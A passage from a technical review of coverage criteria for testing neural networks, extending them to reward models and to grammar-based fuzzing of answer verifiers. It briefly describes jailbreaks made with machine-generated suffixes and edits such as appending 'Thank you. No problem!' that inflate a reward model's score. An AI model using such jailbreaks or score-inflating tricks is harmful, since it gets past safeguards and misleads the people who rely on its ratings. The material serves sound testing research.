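The covariance cov(n_i, n_j) measures how much the outputs of two neurons vary together over the test set. When i and j are the same neuron, it is that neuron's variance, the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean. The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. A test set scores highly if it spreads the neurons' outputs widely.

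Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, found that the older criteria fall into two groups. Plain neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, top-k coverage and the surprise measures rise and fall together. Boundary and strong activation coverage correlate with each other but only weakly with the rest. A negative result for neuron coverage therefore makes a positive one for k-multisection coverage less likely.

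### What the studies count as a fault

In ordinary software, a fault is a mistake in the code, and a failure is the wrong behavior it causes. Neural networks have failures but no faulty line of code, so researchers have counted quite different things as faults.

Many studies count adversarial examples as faults. These are inputs changed slightly, usually by following the gradient, until the network misclassifies them. They show how a network responds to an attacker, but almost any network has many of them, and few would turn up in ordinary use. Other studies count natural misclassifications, which are ordinary test images that the network gets wrong. A third approach is to group misclassifications by their likely cause and count the groups. Suppose a digit classifier misreads forty 7s because they have a bar through the stem, and also misreads one smudged 4 and one very thin 0. That makes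 42 misclassifications but perhaps three faults. By that count, a test set with one image of each kind finds as many faults as a test set with all 42.

Whether coverage correlates with faults can depend on whether the test set includes adversarial inputs. Early evidence for the refined criteria came largely from adding adversarial examples to a test set and observing that coverage rose. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults researchers had credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial examples. Adversarial inputs may produce unusual activations, but a test set with unusual activations doesn't necessarily contain many natural errors. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, cite several studies that found a correlation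 between coverage and faults when the test set included adversarial inputs, and no significant correlation when it didn't.

### Coverage and robustness

Robustness is a network's resistance to adversarial examples. If coverage measures how well developers have tested a network, and they use the tests to improve it, then higher coverage might correlate with greater robustness.

Dong and colleagues trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. They attacked each classifier in three ways and retrained it on the results of each attack, which gave 100 models in all. For every model they measured coverage on the standard test set and robustness with CLEVER, a score that estimates the size of the smallest change to an image that can alter its classification.

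They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The τ for neuron coverage and the CLEVER scores ranged from −0.16 to −0.29. At −0.2, the model with higher coverage is the more robust one in 40% of pairs. They found only one positive correlation between a coverage criterion and robustness, a weak one for strong activation coverage on CIFAR-10.

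All the models for a given dataset faced the same test images, so differences in coverage came from the networks, not the tests. The comparison therefore shows that a developer can't infer a network's robustness from its coverage. It doesn't show whether one test set finds more faults than another in the same network, which is closer to what a fuzzer needs. The second part of the study is more relevant. Dong and colleagues checked whether the attacks that raised coverage most also led to the largest gains in robustness after retraining, and found no positive correlation for any criterion.

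Yan and colleagues studied retraining more directly, using eight models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They generated a large pool of adversarial examples, added the 250 that raised a coverage criterion most to the training set, and repeated the selection for ten rounds. Retraining on each enlarged set produced a series of models whose training data had steadily higher coverage. The correlations between coverage and eleven measures of robustness and attack quality were all between −0.4 and 0.4, with no consistent direction.

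Here the number of images grew along with coverage, which would normally make coverage look more useful than it is. That makes the lack of a clear correlation more striking. But even the last round had added only 2,500 images to training sets of 50,000 or more, which may have been too few to change robustness much. Plain neuron coverage also could not rise at the low thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, because the original training data already covered every neuron.

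Yan and colleagues also compared the coverage-guided fuzzer DeepHunter with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient while keeping the total change within a limit. The coverage-guided methods usually made larger changes that a person could see. Some of the resulting errors may be weak evidence of a fault in the network, just as a program's failure on input that breaks its stated requirements is weak evidence of a bug.

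Models retrained on coverage-guided examples resisted new examples of that kind but gained little protection against PGD examples, and models retrained on PGD examples still failed on coverage-guided ones.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the work on four datasets, one of which had higher-resolution images. Inputs that improved coverage were no better for retraining than inputs that did not, and coverage-driven methods were again less effective overall than gradient-based ones. They also confirmed that retraining on gradient-based examples does not repair the failures that coverage-driven tests find. Yan and colleagues had suspected that this was because DeepHunter can rotate or blur an image in ways that a gradient method can't. But when Yang and colleagues restricted the coverage-driven method to changes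 that a gradient method could also make, retraining on gradient-based examples still did not repair the failures.

This is the best argument in these studies for using a coverage-guided fuzzer alongside a gradient attack, since each finds failures that retraining on the other's examples doesn't fix. It is not strong evidence for the coverage measure, because the two methods also search differently and stop at different distances from the original image. A random search using the same image changes as DeepHunter might find similar failures.

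### Test sets of equal size

Harel-Canada and colleagues held test suite size constant at 100 images. They generated 2,095 suites for eight networks: four for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and two that steer a car. To vary coverage, they modified two standard attacks by adding a term that rewards spreading activity evenly across the neurons of a layer. They measured defects by the attack's success rate, the share of altered images that a network gets wrong.

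Testing eight networks with two attacks and four thresholds for neuron coverage gave 64 correlations. Only two were positive and strong, meaning at least 0.7, and 33 were negative. That is a high bar, and for ResNet56, one of the CIFAR-10 networks, five of the eight correlations lay between 0.52 and 0.59. But both strong correlations came from a ten-layer digit classifier, while a five-layer classifier of the same type had mostly negative ones. A tester with a new network could not know in advance whether the correlation would be positive or negative.

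The way they raised coverage probably explains some of the negative results. Requiring an attack to spread activity across neurons gives it a second goal that competes with fooling the classifier. Average success fell steadily from 65% when the extra term had no weight to 35% at the highest weight. This shows that pursuing coverage as a goal can make a search less successful, but not that high-coverage images are poor tests in general. DeepXplore's coverage term also makes coverage a goal, and the number of disagreements fell there too.

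Harel-Canada and colleagues also found that raising coverage tended to make images look less natural. It pushed the network's answers toward a few classes as well, because some classes activate more neurons than others. In one test, they altered 300 digit images, 30 of each digit, to raise neuron coverage by about 40%. The network then labeled 45% of them as 8s, the digit with the highest coverage to begin with. They also examined images from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a similar tool for driving networks. Many driving scenes had become completely white but kept their original steering labels. A wrong steering angle on a blank image is not evidence of a fault, because no driver could steer from one.

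All of this concerns altered images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used only natural ones, and compared coverage with a simpler idea: choosing test images that differ from each other. Their measure, geometric diversity, never runs the network under test. A separate network, VGG-16, turns each image into a list of features, and the diversity of a set is

G(S) = det(V · Vᵀ)

where each row of V holds the features of one image. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 1. If the second image has features (0.8, 0.6) instead, it is more like the first and the determinant falls to 0.36. For two identical images it is 0.

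To count faults, they collected every image that a network misclassified and added the true and predicted labels to its VGG-16 features. They then clustered the images and counted each cluster as one fault. For one MNIST network, 9,270 misclassified training and test images gave 85 clusters. To test whether a cluster behaves like a single fault, they retrained two CIFAR-10 networks on 85% of the images in a cluster. Average accuracy on the remaining 15% rose from zero to 67% for one network and 69% for the other, but on other clusters it reached only 28% and 30%. The clusters therefore seem to separate the causes of errors, though imperfectly, since retraining on one cluster also corrected some images in others.

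For each network, Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random sets of test images at each of five sizes. They then calculated Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranking of the sets by coverage or diversity with their ranking by faults found. These are the results for LeNet-1, a small MNIST classifier:

| Images per set | Geometric diversity | Neuron coverage | Boundary coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
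| 100 | 0.33 | 0.06 | −0.30 |
| 200 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 300 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.33 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.03 | −0.13 |

Boundary coverage correlated significantly with fewer faults in sets of 100 images and with more faults in sets of 200, so a single significant result can be misleading. With dozens of correlations, each computed from 60 sets, a few will pass the usual test of significance by chance. Neuron coverage passed at two set sizes for another MNIST network, and top-k coverage passed at three for a CIFAR-10 network, but no coverage criterion was consistent across networks.

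Geometric diversity correlated consistently but weakly with faults, at 0.25 to 0.39 on four pairings of network and dataset. Even 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the rankings. Diversity may also have had an unfair advantage, because both the diversity score and the clusters came from VGG-16 features. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether diverse sets cover more clusters of any kind, including clusters of correctly classified images. They found no positive link between the number of such clusters and the number of faults, which eases the concern but doesn't rule out an advantage from the shared features.

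Their networks also made many more errors than usual. LeNet-1 classified only 84.5% of MNIST images correctly, whereas Dong and colleagues rejected any MNIST model below 98%. A good classifier has fewer and rarer faults, so random sets of 100 images might reveal too few of them to compare the sets.

### Evidence for newer criteria

Supporters of coverage can reply that these studies mostly tested crude measures. *NPC* (2022) responds to the negative findings by proposing neuron path coverage. The method identifies the neurons that matter most to a decision and links them from layer to layer into a path, much like an input's route through the branches of a program, rather than counting neurons one at a time. Two inputs that activate many of the same neurons can therefore count as different if their paths differ. The paper reports that path coverage responds to natural errors as well as to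 adversarial examples. It also reports a strong correlation with output impartiality, the even spread of answers across classes that neuron coverage tended to reduce in Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiments.

That improves on plain neuron coverage, but a test set can produce an even spread of answers without finding faults. For example, a set with 10 easy images of each digit would have perfect impartiality and might expose no faults.

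Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, mention another candidate, input distribution coverage, which its developers report correlates strongly with fault detection. It uses a second network to compress each input into a few underlying features, then counts how many combinations of those features the tests include. It doesn't use the tested network's neurons. Like the results for geometric diversity, this correlation suggests that varied inputs may be more useful than varied activations.

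Kim and colleagues devote most of their paper to NLC, which they credit with several strengths. It was the only criterion to meet all eight of Yuan and colleagues' requirements for a coverage criterion, which include using neurons' exact outputs, accounting for how neurons vary together, running efficiently on the hardware used for neural networks and needing no settings from the tester. The lack of settings is an advantage because neuron coverage depends heavily on its threshold. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, NLC also did better than other criteria at judging test sets and at guiding a search for new inputs. Kim and colleagues dispute the experiment on judging test sets but call the one on guiding a search properly designed.

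### Why NLC can fall when tests are added

The critique by Kim and colleagues is about what a coverage criterion has to do. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had earlier helped to devise surprise coverage, a rival to the measure they were reviewing, but their main objection rests on simple arithmetic.

A criterion should be monotonic, meaning that adding a test never lowers coverage. Code coverage always has this property, because a new test can't undo the running of a line. NLC lacks it. Suppose two test inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is

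(10² + 10²) / 2 = 100

Now add two tests that give outputs of +5 and −5. The mean is still 0, but the variance drops to

(10² + 10² + 5² + 5²) / 4 = 62.5

The larger test set includes everything in the smaller one and can only find more faults, yet its score is 37.5% lower.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem, so they kept a new batch of inputs only if it raised the score. With this rule, the same tests can score differently depending on their order. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the fuzzer discards +5 and −5. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5.

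k-multisection coverage has neither problem. Divide the range from −10 to 10 into five sections, each 4 wide. The outputs +10 and −10 reach the two outermost sections, for 40% coverage, and +5 and −5 reach two more, for 80%. The total is 80% in any order. The cost is that someone has to choose the number of sections, which is the kind of setting that NLC's designers wanted to avoid.

To measure how much order matters, Kim and colleagues shuffled the standard test images 20 times and computed NLC after each shuffle, for three networks on each of two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the gap was 7.46% to 10.42%. These gaps are much smaller than in the example with four tests, but reordering the images could still reverse a comparison between two test sets with similar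 scores.

NLC also has no maximum, so a developer can't tell how much testing remains. And it discards much of the information it was meant to capture. Kim and colleagues give two covariance matrices for a layer of three neurons. In one, the first neuron varies with the second and the second with the third, while in the other, only the first and third vary together. The entries of each matrix add up to 16, so NLC can't distinguish them. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, which is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second, though they acknowledge that this wouldn't fix the other problems. NLC loses more information when it adds up the layers. In every network they tested, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the score, so the score reflected little of the rest of the network.

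This is more serious for an adequacy criterion, which has to be monotonic, independent of order and bounded, than for a feedback signal, which can do without some of those properties. For example, TensorFuzz's nearest-neighbour rule also depends on order. With L = 1 and a single neuron, activations of 0, 0.9 and 1.8, in that order, leave two inputs in the corpus, but if 0.9 comes first, the fuzzer discards both of the others. Kim and colleagues accept that, apart from its lack of monotonicity, NLC could still guide a test generator. The example points to a weakness in that use too, because a fuzzer that has already found +10 and −10 would discard everything in between, including inputs near the boundary between two classes.

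Kim and colleagues also object to how Yuan and colleagues decided which test sets deserved a high score. In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues compared the 10,000 original test images with 1,000 images that had small adversarial changes but were still classified the same way. They assumed that the original set was better, and only NLC scored it higher. Kim and colleagues reply that the altered images lie closer to the network's decision boundaries and may be good at exposing faults. To check, they planted 101 faults in CIFAR-10 classifiers, imitating common developer mistakes. The original images exposed 44 of the faults, and a set of altered images exposed 46.

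A difference of two faults hardly shows that the altered images are better. Kim and colleagues also describe altering the whole original test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 of its images, so the new comparison doesn't reproduce the difference in size that was part of the original argument. Planting faults is still a sounder way to compare test sets than assuming which one is better. Kim and colleagues recommend it for comparing coverage criteria until someone assembles a good collection of real faults. They also propose building a series of test sets in which each contains the one before, so that nobody has to guess which is stronger.

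## Studies of neuron coverage in language models, and what they imply for reward models

Apart from its final layer, a reward model is typically an ordinary language model, as *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes, so the closest available evidence comes from studies of coverage in language models rather than image classifiers. The broadest of these studies, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), examines whether coverage criteria designed for image classifiers are useful for testing text models.

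### What counts as a neuron in a transformer

Modern language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention module, which lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each vector separately. Ren and colleagues count the outputs of both modules as neurons, along with the feed-forward network's inner layer and the attention results before their final projection. They leave out the attention module's query, key and value vectors. Queries and keys determine how much each token draws on the others, and values hold the information it draws.

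Ren and colleagues average each neuron's outputs over all the tokens in a text. This keeps longer texts from having an advantage, but it also hides brief effects. If a neuron outputs 5 on one token of a 100-token text and 0 on the other 99, its average is 0.05, so it counts as inactive under a coverage threshold of 0.5. If a reward model overrates texts that contain some stock phrase, the effect might show up only as a brief spike like this.

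Several criteria require tracking too much data to be practical. Plain neuron coverage needs one yes-or-no record per neuron. NLC needs a number for every pair of neurons in a layer, which is 16 million numbers for a layer of 4,000. Criteria that count paths through successive layers are impractical, since there are a billion paths through three layers of 1,000 neurons each. Ren and colleagues kept neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, NLC and its variant NLC+, which ignores any input that would lower the score. They also kept causality-aware coverage, which estimates how many of the causal links between neurons in neighboring layers the tests reveal.

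Their results tables cover BERT (2018, 110 million parameters), T5 (2019, 220 million) and a Llama model from 2023 (7 billion). The tasks were sorting news by topic, judging sentiment, spotting duplicate questions, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, translating and summarizing. These models are old and much smaller than the leading models of 2026. The size gap matters less for reward models, many of which are also small. Skywork-V2-8B, the model that gave higher scores to triple-spaced text, is about as large as the Llama model. The difference in tasks matters more, because none of them involves ranking two responses.

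### Errors add little coverage beyond what noise adds

Adding adversarial examples to a test set often raises coverage, but so can adding any new input, so Ren and colleagues included a control. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of the set. In one, small changes to letters or words made the model misclassify the texts, while in the other, similar changes did not affect its answers. In their example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" leaves the model's answer the same, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changes it.

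These are the increases in coverage for the decoder-only models, the type to which Llama belongs:

| Criterion | Adding harmless noise | Adding misclassified texts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 points | 22.1 points |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 points | 22.6 points |
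| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |

Ren and colleagues report that, averaged over all criteria and types of model, misclassified texts raised coverage by 0.32 percentage points more than correctly classified ones, though their paper also gives 0.28. The difference is small but probably real for some criteria, since strong activation coverage and causality-aware coverage rose significantly more for errors in all three types of model. Even so, a fuzzer that stored every input that raised boundary coverage would store harmless typos almost as readily as errors.

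Two problems from the image studies also appeared with text. At a threshold of 0.25, the original texts already covered all of BERT's neurons, so more tests could not increase coverage. Adding misclassified texts to the set always lowered NLC, which is the lack of monotonicity that Kim and colleagues object to.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported more encouraging results on an easier problem in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*. They compared ordinary queries with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. Neuron coverage differed clearly between the two, and a detector built on activations told them apart with 93.61% average accuracy. In a preliminary experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers made jailbreaks by adding machine-generated suffixes to harmful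 requests. These jailbreaks clustered with the plain harmful requests in an early block, but the two groups had separated by the last block.

Detecting known jailbreaks is useful for security, but the researchers already knew which queries were attacks, and the attacks looked nothing like ordinary questions. The result shows that activations respond to unusual inputs. It leaves open whether searching for unusual activations would reveal unknown faults.

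### Coverage and the variety of a test set

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with a set of the same size that combined a small part of the originals with slightly altered copies. A third, larger set held even more copies. A good criterion should give the originals the highest coverage, then the larger set with copies, then the smaller one. This order held in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model on classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarization. For the Llama model, strong activation coverage was 45.1% on the originals, 36.4% on the larger set with copies and 26.5% on the smaller one.

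They ran a similar test of class balance, using 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 combinations. With BERT and a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage went from 59.0% to 67.5% to 83.0%. Only the second increase provides much evidence about balance, because the first came from doubling the number of texts, which raises most of these measures anyway.

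These tests are easy to pass. Comparing the texts is enough to spot a set made mostly of near-copies, and anyone with labeled data can count the classes. Variety is also only weakly related to finding faults. In Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiments on images, even the best diversity measure had correlations with faults of no more than 0.39.

### Coverage as a guide for fuzzing text

In their most relevant experiment, Ren and colleagues ran a fuzzer. They started from 1,000 texts and mutated them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. They avoided swapping words around, because "I saw a man with a telescope" means something different from "I saw a telescope with a man". The fuzzer saved any mutated text that changed the model's answer, and put any other text that raised coverage back in the queue for more mutation. Each method produced 10,000 texts.

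| Feedback signal | Texts that changed the answer | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 | not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The 4.56% in the abstract is the difference in percentage points between the first and last rows, which amounts to 29% more failures than random mutation found. The 3.35% in the introduction doesn't match anything in the results. Neuron coverage alone found 15 more failures than random mutation, and two runs of random mutation could easily differ by more than that.

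On translation and summarization, Ren and colleagues measured how much the mutations lowered BLEU, a score for how closely an output matches a reference text. Random mutation lowered it by 7.11%, and mutation guided by all three criteria lowered it by 10.65%, but the guided run took more than two hours.

An improvement of 29% would be worth having if the coverage signal caused it, but the baseline has the weakness that TensorFuzz's may have had. As Ren and colleagues describe it, random mutation changed only the initial texts, whereas the guided fuzzer could build on its earlier changes. A text that has gone through several rounds of synonym and tense changes is further from the original and more likely to get a different answer, sometimes because its meaning has changed. Plain neuron coverage was close to its maximum at low thresholds, so the fuzzer guided by it may have stored few texts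 and gained little from repeated mutation.

Ren and colleagues say that combining all three criteria produces a larger gain because each captures a different aspect of the model. But under the usual definitions, any input that raises strong activation coverage also raises boundary coverage, so combining those two should add nothing. The increase from 1,815 to 2,045 would then have to come from neuron coverage, which had almost no effect by itself, or from chance or some detail of the implementation.

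### Prompt requirements and interpretable features

Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, measure how well a test set covers the requirements in a prompt, rather than the neurons in a model. They study code that a language model writes from a description. In one example, the description asks for a function that averages the integers from n to m, rounds the result, converts it to binary, and returns −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty version leaves out the last rule. Two ordinary tests run every line of that version and pass, because it has no line for the missing rule.

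Tambon and colleagues check whether a test covers a requirement by asking a language model whether the test follows from the prompt, then asking again while artificially increasing the model's attention to that requirement. The requirement counts as covered if the extra attention makes the model more confident that the test follows. On two benchmarks, tests generated to cover requirements found 49% and 57% of the faults, while tests generated to cover code found 18% and 24%.

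That experiment tested generated programs rather than models, but the idea still suits graders quite well, because a prompt to a reward model often contains requirements too. If a user asks for a three-sentence summary that mentions the cost, a tester can write one response that is too long and another that omits the cost, and compare each with a response that meets both conditions. Each requirement gives a pair of responses in which the tester knows which one should score higher, information that counting neurons can't provide.

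Interpretable features are another candidate. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-describes a model's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something recognizable. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, found one that responds to questions about robbery and another that responds to the word "According". They ask a language model which features are relevant to a task, discard the rest, and define

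feature coverage = relevant features active in the dataset / relevant features active in a large reference collection

If the reference collection activates 200 relevant features and a dataset activates 150 of them, its coverage is 75%, and the missing 50 show what kind of examples to write next. Li and colleagues generated examples for the missing features and trained models on them. On reward modeling, one of their four tasks, accuracy rose from 62.9% for the baseline to 76.2%, compared with 72.8% for the best rival method for generating data. They also report a correlation of 0.95 between feature coverage and performance, but that figure is for detecting toxic text.

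This is good evidence that feature coverage helps in choosing training data, but test data serves a different purpose. A test is useful only if it exposes an error, while training examples on a missing topic can teach a model something even if it would have handled most of them correctly.

Researchers have also extracted features from reward models themselves. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs of responses, mostly concerned with safety, and extracted 16,384 features. To find the ones that matter for ranking, they compared each feature's total activation on the preferred responses, h⁺, with its total on the rejected ones, h⁻:

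s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C, the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, keeps s from taking extreme values for rarely active features. If h⁺ is 30, h⁻ is 10 and C is 10, then s is 0.4. Shi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the features with the largest differences and kept 32 as related to safety. They used this list to find influential training pairs, but a tester could measure coverage over a similar list instead of over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

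Features can help a person find real faults. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher looked for the features that most influenced a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores, then wrote responses to trigger them. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score considerably. One commenter asked whether this was any better than reading high-scoring responses and noticing that they often say thank you, which the commenter believed AI companies already do. The reply was that features also show what else an edit has changed, such as punctuation. That is a fair point, but the post doesn't compare the two methods.

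### The closest study of real reward models

No published study seems to measure a test set's neuron coverage or feature coverage on a reward model, or check whether higher coverage exposes more wrong rankings. The closest is *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), which tests whether a reward model's activations can be used to detect wrong rankings. GPT-4o took pairs of responses that a reward model had ranked correctly and reworded both responses, a few words at a time, until the ranking flipped. A small classifier then had to tell the flipped pairs from the originals.

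On a harmlessness dataset, with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, the classifier was right 50.9% of the time using raw activations, little better than guessing. Using features from a sparse autoencoder, it was right 94.6% of the time. The same classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o.

This result is weak evidence that features detect errors that neurons miss, because the experiment lacks the control that Ren and colleagues used. All the altered pairs had flipped, and all the unaltered pairs were ranked correctly, so the classifier could have succeeded by recognizing GPT-4o's rewording. The drop with a different rewriter suggests that it partly relied on this.

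The classifier's input makes this more likely. It received the size of the difference between the two responses on each feature, without the sign:

d = |f(A) − f(B)|

Swapping A and B leaves d unchanged, so the classifier couldn't use d to determine which response was supposed to win. It could have detected that two responses had become nearly tied, since the rewording stopped as soon as the ranking flipped, but it had no direct way to detect a wrong order. A better comparison would include reworded pairs that the reward model still ranked correctly.

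### From language models to reward models

Some of these findings should carry over to reward models. Reward models have the same kinds of modules as the models that Ren and colleagues tested, so the definitions of a neuron apply unchanged, and measuring coverage should take similar computing resources for a model of the same size. Coverage will probably saturate at low thresholds too. Harmless changes to a response should raise coverage nearly as much as changes that cause an error, because most of the increase in their tests came from the text being new. A developer could also treat very low coverage as a sign that a set of test responses consists mostly of near-copies.

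The gain in the fuzzing experiment is much weaker support for using coverage to fuzz reward models. Ren and colleagues counted a failure when a small edit changed a classifier's answer. But when a reward model lowers its score for a clumsy synonym or a repeated word, the lower score may be correct. A reward model fails when it ranks responses wrongly, and the errors that matter most are in ranking fluent responses that a policy might write.

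Such faults need not involve unusual activations. Suppose a reward model favors long answers. Long and short answers are both common in its training data and in ordinary test sets. Tests could reach maximum coverage without ever pairing a long, poor answer with a short, good one. Boundary and strong activation coverage, the two criteria that did best individually in the fuzzing experiment, could even steer testing away from this fault, because they favor inputs that push neurons outside their normal range.

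Two reward models that differ only in their final layer will also have identical neuron coverage on every test set, even if one ranks every pair of responses correctly and the other ranks every pair wrongly. Suppose the last block produces activations of (2, 1) for response A and (1, 2) for response B. A final layer with weights (1, 0) gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, while weights of (0, 1) reverse the scores. Code coverage doesn't show whether an output is wrong either, but it does show which lines no test has run. The final layer of a reward model contributes to every score, so it has no equivalent of an unrun line.

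A reward model's activations may still be useful for testing. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the whole text and looked at one text at a time. A measure based on the difference between two responses, or on features known to affect the score, might do better. Researchers could test this by rewording many pairs of responses with the same language model, having people confirm that the better response is still better, and checking whether new feature differences are more common among the pairs that the reward model gets wrong than among those it gets right. If they are, a fuzzer that stores pairs with new feature differences should find more wrong rankings than one that stores the same number of pairs at random.

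## Experiments with planted bugs: grammars and templates against verifiers

Verifiers are easier to fuzz than reward models because they are ordinary programs and the task usually determines which responses are wrong. Testers mostly lack responses that the parser accepts but that are wrong in some specific way, and a grammar can generate these.

### Generating text from a grammar

The Fuzzing Book's *Fuzzing with Grammars*, a chapter of an online textbook, builds grammars from production rules. Each rule names a symbol and lists what may replace it. These two describe whole numbers:

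```
INTEGER → DIGIT  |  DIGIT INTEGER
DIGIT   → any single character from 0 to 9
```

The bar separates alternatives, and the generator picks among them at random. It might expand the start symbol, INTEGER, to DIGIT INTEGER, then 7 INTEGER, then 7 DIGIT, then 73. Because INTEGER appears in its own rule, two lines can describe numbers of any length. A six-rule grammar for arithmetic in the same chapter produced 6 + -(++(2 * +----1.7)) - (9).

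Recursion also means the generator may never finish. The textbook's simple generator rejects any replacement that would leave too many symbols to expand, but it can still run forever. The Fuzzing Book's *Efficient Grammar Fuzzing* gives a version of the arithmetic grammar in which the only replacement under the limit wraps the expression in another pair of parentheses, so the generator keeps adding parentheses. Gopinath and colleagues use a safer limit, where the generator prefers replacements that lead to literal text once the text reaches a maximum length.

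If the generator records its replacements, it gets a tree with the start symbol at the root and the text at the leaves. A fuzzer can then mutate the tree instead of the characters. The mutator in *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation* (2025) swaps two subtrees expanded from the same symbol, which turns euclid(0,2) into euclid(2,0) and always leaves the input valid. *Superion* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) also takes subtrees from a second stored input. With 100 subtrees in the first input and 500 in the second, there are 100 × (100 + 500) = 60,000 possible replacements, so Superion limits the number and size of the subtrees it tries. The tool, which extends AFL, found 31 new bugs in an XML library and three JavaScript engines, and AFL found six of them.

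Valid syntax alone may not improve code coverage much. *Towards the Systematic Testing of Regular Expression Engines* (2026) compares three fuzzers on software that matches text against search patterns. A fuzzer that mutated bytes reached 11.81% of the jumps in the code, and one that swapped subtrees of the same type reached only 12.66%. A third, which also matched each subtree to its surroundings, reached 40.12%. It made about 40,000 runs, while the byte-level fuzzer made 156 million. The third fuzzer started from 1,000 patterns drawn from a large collection, so some of its advantage may have come from starting with realistic inputs. A tester of verifiers could get similarly realistic inputs by sampling responses from a model.

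### Breaking the rules on purpose

Almost valid inputs trigger many parser bugs, but a grammar doesn't generate them. The Fuzzing Book suggests generating valid inputs and then mutating their characters, which gives near misses such as a web address that begins "hht://".

Another way is to mutate the grammar. Kozyreva and Hoque (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5*, did this for a format used in digital signatures. Their 13 operators include deleting a field, swapping two fields, appending a stray byte, and reversing a constraint, so that "at least 8 bytes of padding" becomes "fewer than 8". They ran the resulting inputs on 48 implementations and compared the verdicts with those of a formally verified checker.

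This is close to fuzzing a grader, because a signature checker also accepts or rejects, and accepting a forged signature is a false positive. The method reproduced 10 of 13 known kinds of violation, including all five that could allow forgery. But few people who test AI graders have a formally verified checker to compare with.

### Generators written by language models

Writing a generator by hand can be a large project. Csmith, which generates C programs for testing compilers, has more than 80,000 lines of code, according to *Fuzz4All* (Xia, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2024). *Fuzz4All* has a language model write the test programs directly. This requires a model call for every batch of inputs, so later tools use the model to write the generator instead. In *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), model calls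 for a 24-hour run cost less than $0.20. The agent in *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) runs and debugs the generators it writes. In *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026), which covers tests on 21 input languages, the model only annotates example files before fuzzing begins.

These generators may not produce what the tester asked for. Kozyreva and Hoque had GPT-5-nano write a script for each of 1,500 altered grammars. Almost all the scripts (99.8%) ran, but only 17.5% followed the altered grammar. GPT-5-nano is a small model, and stronger ones would probably do better. The error matters more when the tester relies on the generator to label the wrong responses, since a script that doesn't follow its instructions may mislabel a response.

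### A grammar for math responses

Suppose the question is "What is 6 × 7?" and the task asks for a marked final answer. This grammar produces responses with some reasoning, optional extra numbers and a final answer:

```
RESPONSE  → REASONING EXTRA FINAL
REASONING → "6 × 7 = " NUMBER ". "
EXTRA     → nothing  |  "Or is it " NUMBER "? " EXTRA
FINAL     → "Final answer: " NUMBER
NUMBER    → "42"  |  "48"  |  "36"
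```

One series of replacements runs as follows:

```
RESPONSE
REASONING EXTRA FINAL
6 × 7 = NUMBER. EXTRA FINAL
6 × 7 = 42. EXTRA FINAL
6 × 7 = 42. FINAL
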